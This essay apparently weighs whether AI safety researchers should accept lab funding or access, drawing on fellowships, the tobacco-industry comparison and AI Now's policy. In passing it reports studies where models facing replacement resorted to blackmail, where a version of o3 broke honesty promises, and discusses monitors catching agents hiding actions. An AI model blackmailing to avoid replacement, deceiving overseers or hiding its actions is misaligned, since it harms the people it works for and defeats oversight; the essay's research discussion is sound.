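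Both companies want fellows to publish. Anthropic aims for a public output, such as a paper, and reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship. OpenAI expects a paper, dataset, benchmark or something similar by the end of its program. But in their announcements, neither company mentions a right to publish or explains who reviews drafts and what happens if the lab objects. The fellows' contracts may cover this. Some of Anthropic's other fellows may still be writing, and some projects fail, so their lack of publications isn't evidence of suppression.

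At least one project shows that fellows can publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals, some models from several labs resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Anthropic lists this project among the programme's achievements. This is a good sign, but publishing a study that found Claude worse than its rivals would be a harder test, because this result applied to the whole industry and supported Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI.

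### Advice without a vote

Even if all three premises are true, they support letting labs advise on research more than giving them a vote on grants.

Suppose a fund averages the scores of five reviewers and supports proposals that reach 7.5 out of 10. Four independent reviewers give Petra's proposal an 8. If the fifth reviewer works for a lab and gives it a 2, the average falls to 6.8 and she gets no funding. If the lab instead sends the panel a written comment that her method won't work on large models, the four reviewers can check whether this is true. They may lower their scores, or they may decide that the lab just doesn't like the question.

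Anthropic's *Recommendations* describes problems that members of the company's alignment team thought important. Anthropic offered the list as a "tasting menu" for other researchers and said it was not coordinating or supporting work on it. The company added that it would like to see progress in many of these areas but couldn't invest in them all.

A public list still influences the agenda, particularly among people who hope to work at Anthropic. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Studying People to Study AI* that technical wording in a call for proposals can discourage researchers who study people from even starting a proposal. A list of technical problems could have the same effect. But anyone can read a public list, criticise it or publish a different one, which is much harder with a private score.

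Lab employees can also give advice through another organisation. MATS (2026) advertised a ten-week fellowship with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and organisations outside the labs. It offered each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for compute, so a fellow can learn from a lab's engineer without being paid by the lab.

Advice has limits because a lab may be unable to describe a problem publicly if the description would help an attacker, although it could brief an intermediary in confidence. The lab will also want a say over how its employees spend their time. It can reasonably decline to lend Petra an engineer for a project it considers hopeless, as long as she can keep her grant and continue without one.

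### The case for taking nothing

Supporters of refusal think that better rules for spending a company's money do not address the problem with funding people who study whether the industry does harm.

1. A company has an interest in what these researchers find.
2. Its support influences them through selection and gratitude, which no contract can prevent.
3. Accepting support makes the company look responsible, whatever the research finds.
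4. Researchers can hold the company to account without its support.
5. So they should take nothing from it.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and industrial selection is good evidence for part of the second. A company can shift a field by choosing which honest researchers to support, so guaranteeing their honesty doesn't prevent that influence.

Gratitude works differently, because it changes the recipient. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* describes how members of the Hare Krishna movement gave flowers to airport passengers, refused to take them back and asked for a donation. People who didn't want the flower often gave money anyway. The article argues that people repay gifts largely unconsciously, so limiting doctors to modest gifts from drug companies won't remove the influence.

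If that is right, a publication guarantee protects Petra from a lab that wants to delete a paragraph, but not from her own reluctance to write it. *Rethinking the Threats to Scientific Balance in Contexts of Litigation and Regulation*, which draws on first-hand experience, suggests that scientists may be easier to influence by praising their independence than by trying to limit it. Scientists who truthfully report that nobody pressured them may still be less impartial than they think.

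None of this measures how gratitude affects AI researchers. *Subconscious value influences on science* argues only that some interests plausibly have significant unconscious effects on people's reasoning. Still, Anthropic has offered its fellows $3,850 a week and months of a mentor's attention, which probably affects them at least as much as the gift of a flower would.

The gratitude argument also applies to foundations, since a researcher may feel just as grateful to a foundation that pays her salary. Her gratitude matters less if she studies AI companies rather than foundations, but it may make her slow to criticise the foundation's ideas about AI risk.

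### The comparison with tobacco

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla use the history of tobacco to show how research funding can benefit a company regardless of the results. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer spread, American tobacco companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with the people who protected public health. They also set up a body to fund independent scientists.

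By 1986 that body could claim to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often made the funding decisions, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received the money, which meant that scientists who had never written in favour of cigarettes were helping to defend them.

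Abdalla and Abdalla think technology companies use academics' reputations in a similar way. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018 about the abuse of social media in elections, he promised that independent academics would study the problem, which could earn him some credit before they had found anything.

A more recent example is OpenAI's fellowship, which the company announced on social media hours after *The New Yorker* reported that it had dissolved two safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). A programme with mentors, dates and office space takes time to arrange, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI created it in response to the report. But five months before any fellow started work, Waters (2026) opened *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* by describing OpenAI as expanding its safety efforts.

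Abdalla and Abdalla examined how common company funding is in the computer science departments at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They found funding information for 33 of the 49 professors who had published on AI ethics. Nineteen of the 33 (58%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point. Including student funding and past jobs raised the figure to 32 (97%).

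The paper treats the 58% as evidence that companies can influence what ethics researchers study. But its own data give the same percentage for AI professors in general, 48 out of 83, so companies don't seem to have singled out the ethicists. The figure also covers professors at four elite universities and counts ties from any point in their careers, though an old award is a much weaker tie than a current salary. The count shows that company ties were common among people who might judge the industry, but not how those ties affected their work.

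The comparison with tobacco has other weaknesses, several of which Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their motives. Nobody has comparable evidence about the technology industry as a whole, so the paper doesn't claim that technology companies set out to corrupt academics. Abdalla and Abdalla also point out that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that an algorithm's effect on democracy is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. Early readers had struggled to see why funding might matter, so they chose tobacco partly because it provokes disgust, which may get readers to take the problem seriously but doesn't add evidence.

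AI safety also differs from tobacco research because an AI lab can often fix the faults that researchers find, and would rather learn about some of them from a researcher than from a customer. A cigarette company had little use for proof that smoking kills, because it couldn't sell a safe cigarette. The comparison with tobacco therefore fits research on whether a lab's product is acceptable much better than research on how to make it safer.

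### AI Now's policy

The AI Now Institute, an American organisation that studies AI's effects on society, has taken no money from corporate donors since mid-2022. It relies on foundation grants, which are generally not tied to specific projects, and it doesn't let any funder dictate its research areas or findings.

AI Now refuses all corporate money. Abdalla and Abdalla's proposal is less strict: it would allow company funding for technical problems and require financial independence only from people who study technology's effects on society. AI Now's policy is simpler to explain and leaves no corporate grants to argue about.

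AI Now shows that an organisation can criticise the industry without the industry's money. But much of its work is on policy, including testimony to New York's city council and a guest report on how AI companies are structured. Researchers can do a lot of this work with laws, company filings and interviews. AI Now's success supports the fourth premise for policy research, but doesn't show that someone could test an unreleased model without the industry's money.

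### Replies to refusal

One reply is that refusal leaves the best-informed work to insiders. Suppose ten groups can assess a lab's unreleased model, and five of them distrust the lab. If those five refuse to cooperate on principle, the lab can choose only among the five that trust it, just as if it had excluded its critics itself.

Refusal can still work if readers of an outside assessment notice who declined to take part. A lab gains little from the assessment when every well-known critic has publicly refused and explained why. But this requires the critics to act together, and readers may trust the lab anyway. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed worried that people already assume labs must be right because they employ the best scientists.

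Another reply is that other funders have agendas too. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which considers how to fund an organisation that would watch for signs of people losing control of AI, favours foundations independent of the AI companies but warns that AI safety philanthropy is "not ideologically neutral". Donors make assumptions about which risks matter and how soon they will arrive, and most of the money is in the United States. A monitor that depended on these donors could miss what worries people elsewhere.

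Google once made a version of this reply when the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit, criticised its funding of academics. Google pointed out that its rival Oracle funded the nonprofit. Abdalla and Abdalla note that by replying this way, Google accepted that a funder's interests can affect research. The exchange doesn't show that every funder is equally bad. Oracle could profit from damage to Google, whereas a foundation that worries too much about extinction may choose the wrong questions but usually has no product to protect.

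The most serious objection to complete refusal is that some research requires access to a company's systems. Abdalla and Abdalla themselves consider it nearly impossible to do critical work on systems protected as trade secrets without the company's permission. They want laws that force companies to give unaffiliated academics access. Until such laws cover unreleased models, a researcher can refuse the lab's money and still accept access, as METR does.

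The second and third premises also apply to accepting access, since a lab can choose which researchers to admit and mention them in a speech. The researcher has to decide whether the public will learn enough to make up for that. The public probably won't learn enough if the lab can veto her paper.

### Matching safeguards to the work

The two arguments are mostly about different kinds of research, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Supporters of involvement usually have in mind a technical problem that both a lab and outsiders want to solve, while supporters of refusal are mostly thinking about research that judges the industry.

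A lab's influence does less harm when the lab also loses if the research is wrong, and when other people can check the result. If a lab persuades Petra to work on a monitor that turns out to be useless, the lab has wasted its time too, and anyone can discover the failure by trying the method on an open-weight model. But the lab may benefit if it persuades her to leave a dangerous ability out of a safety assessment, and other people may lack the access needed to notice the omission.

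| | Joint engineering project | Open-ended theory grant | Published safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the lab help choose the question? | Yes | It can suggest topics publicly | It can point out risks, but the assessor decides |
| Can the lab pay? | Yes, openly | Yes, through an intermediary | Only through a compulsory levy |
| What else should the lab provide? | Engineers and models | Nothing | Access, internal facts and corrections |
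| Who should check the result? | A team that didn't build it | Other theorists | A second reader who can see any redacted evidence |

Suppose an outside researcher and a lab's engineers build a monitor that detects when an AI agent is hiding its actions. The lab should help choose the design, because it knows how its agents behave and will have to run the monitor. Without its help, the monitor would be worse. The researcher needs the right to publish failures as well as successes, with enough detail about the method for others to test it on a different model. The paper should state what the lab did, and neither side should call the project independent.

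The safeguards have to change if the lab later cites the monitor as proof that its agents are safe. Suppose the monitor caught 95% of the hidden actions in the joint tests. Petra and the engineers chose those tests and want their invention to work, so people who didn't help build it should test it with attacks they design themselves. If it then catches only 70%, the lab should use that figure in its safety claims.

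Petra wants an open-ended theory grant to spend three years studying the mathematics of how several AI systems might bargain with each other. She needs no lab access, and OpenAI itself has said that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry. If her proof is wrong, other theorists can find the mistake without a lab's help. Influence over the result is therefore a small danger.

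A major risk is that every funder backs the same few ideas. An AI lab that funds theorists should give the money to an intermediary in advance and have no vote on who gets it. The intermediary should use selectors with different views, and shouldn't require theorists to show every few months that their work is useful to a developer. A theorist can take the lab's money with few worries, although she should object if the lab presents her theorem as evidence that its products are safe.

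Now suppose Petra is writing a published assessment of whether a lab's new model is safe enough to release. The argument for refusing support is strongest in this case, and she should take no money from the lab unless the law requires the lab to pay and someone else distributes the funds. She still has to accept access to the model, because she can't assess it otherwise. The lab can tell her about risks it has noticed, preferably in a document that she publishes with her report. But she should choose what to test, and the lab shouldn't have the power to approve the report's text.

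Petra's own ties also matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the person leading an audit own no shares directly in the audited company, and that everyone else working on it disclose any they own. It doesn't extend the ban to the whole team because many experts on advanced AI own such shares. But banning shares doesn't address bias from gratitude or ambition. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there, so someone who has just finished the fellowship, or is applying for a job at Anthropic, shouldn't lead an assessment of Claude.

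These rules would make it harder to find qualified assessors in a small field, because the people who know a lab's systems best have often worked with the lab. A recent fellow could still explain to the assessors how a tool works, as long as someone else interprets the results.

Some studies belong to more than one category. Apollo Research and OpenAI's joint paper on whether training teaches models to please their graders addressed a shared technical problem, but it also reported that a version of o3 often broke a promise to be honest. OpenAI's part in the design does little to weaken the general finding, which others can try to reproduce on an open-weight model. If OpenAI wanted to use the same experiments to show that a model it sells is honest, it would need assessors who hadn't designed them with OpenAI.
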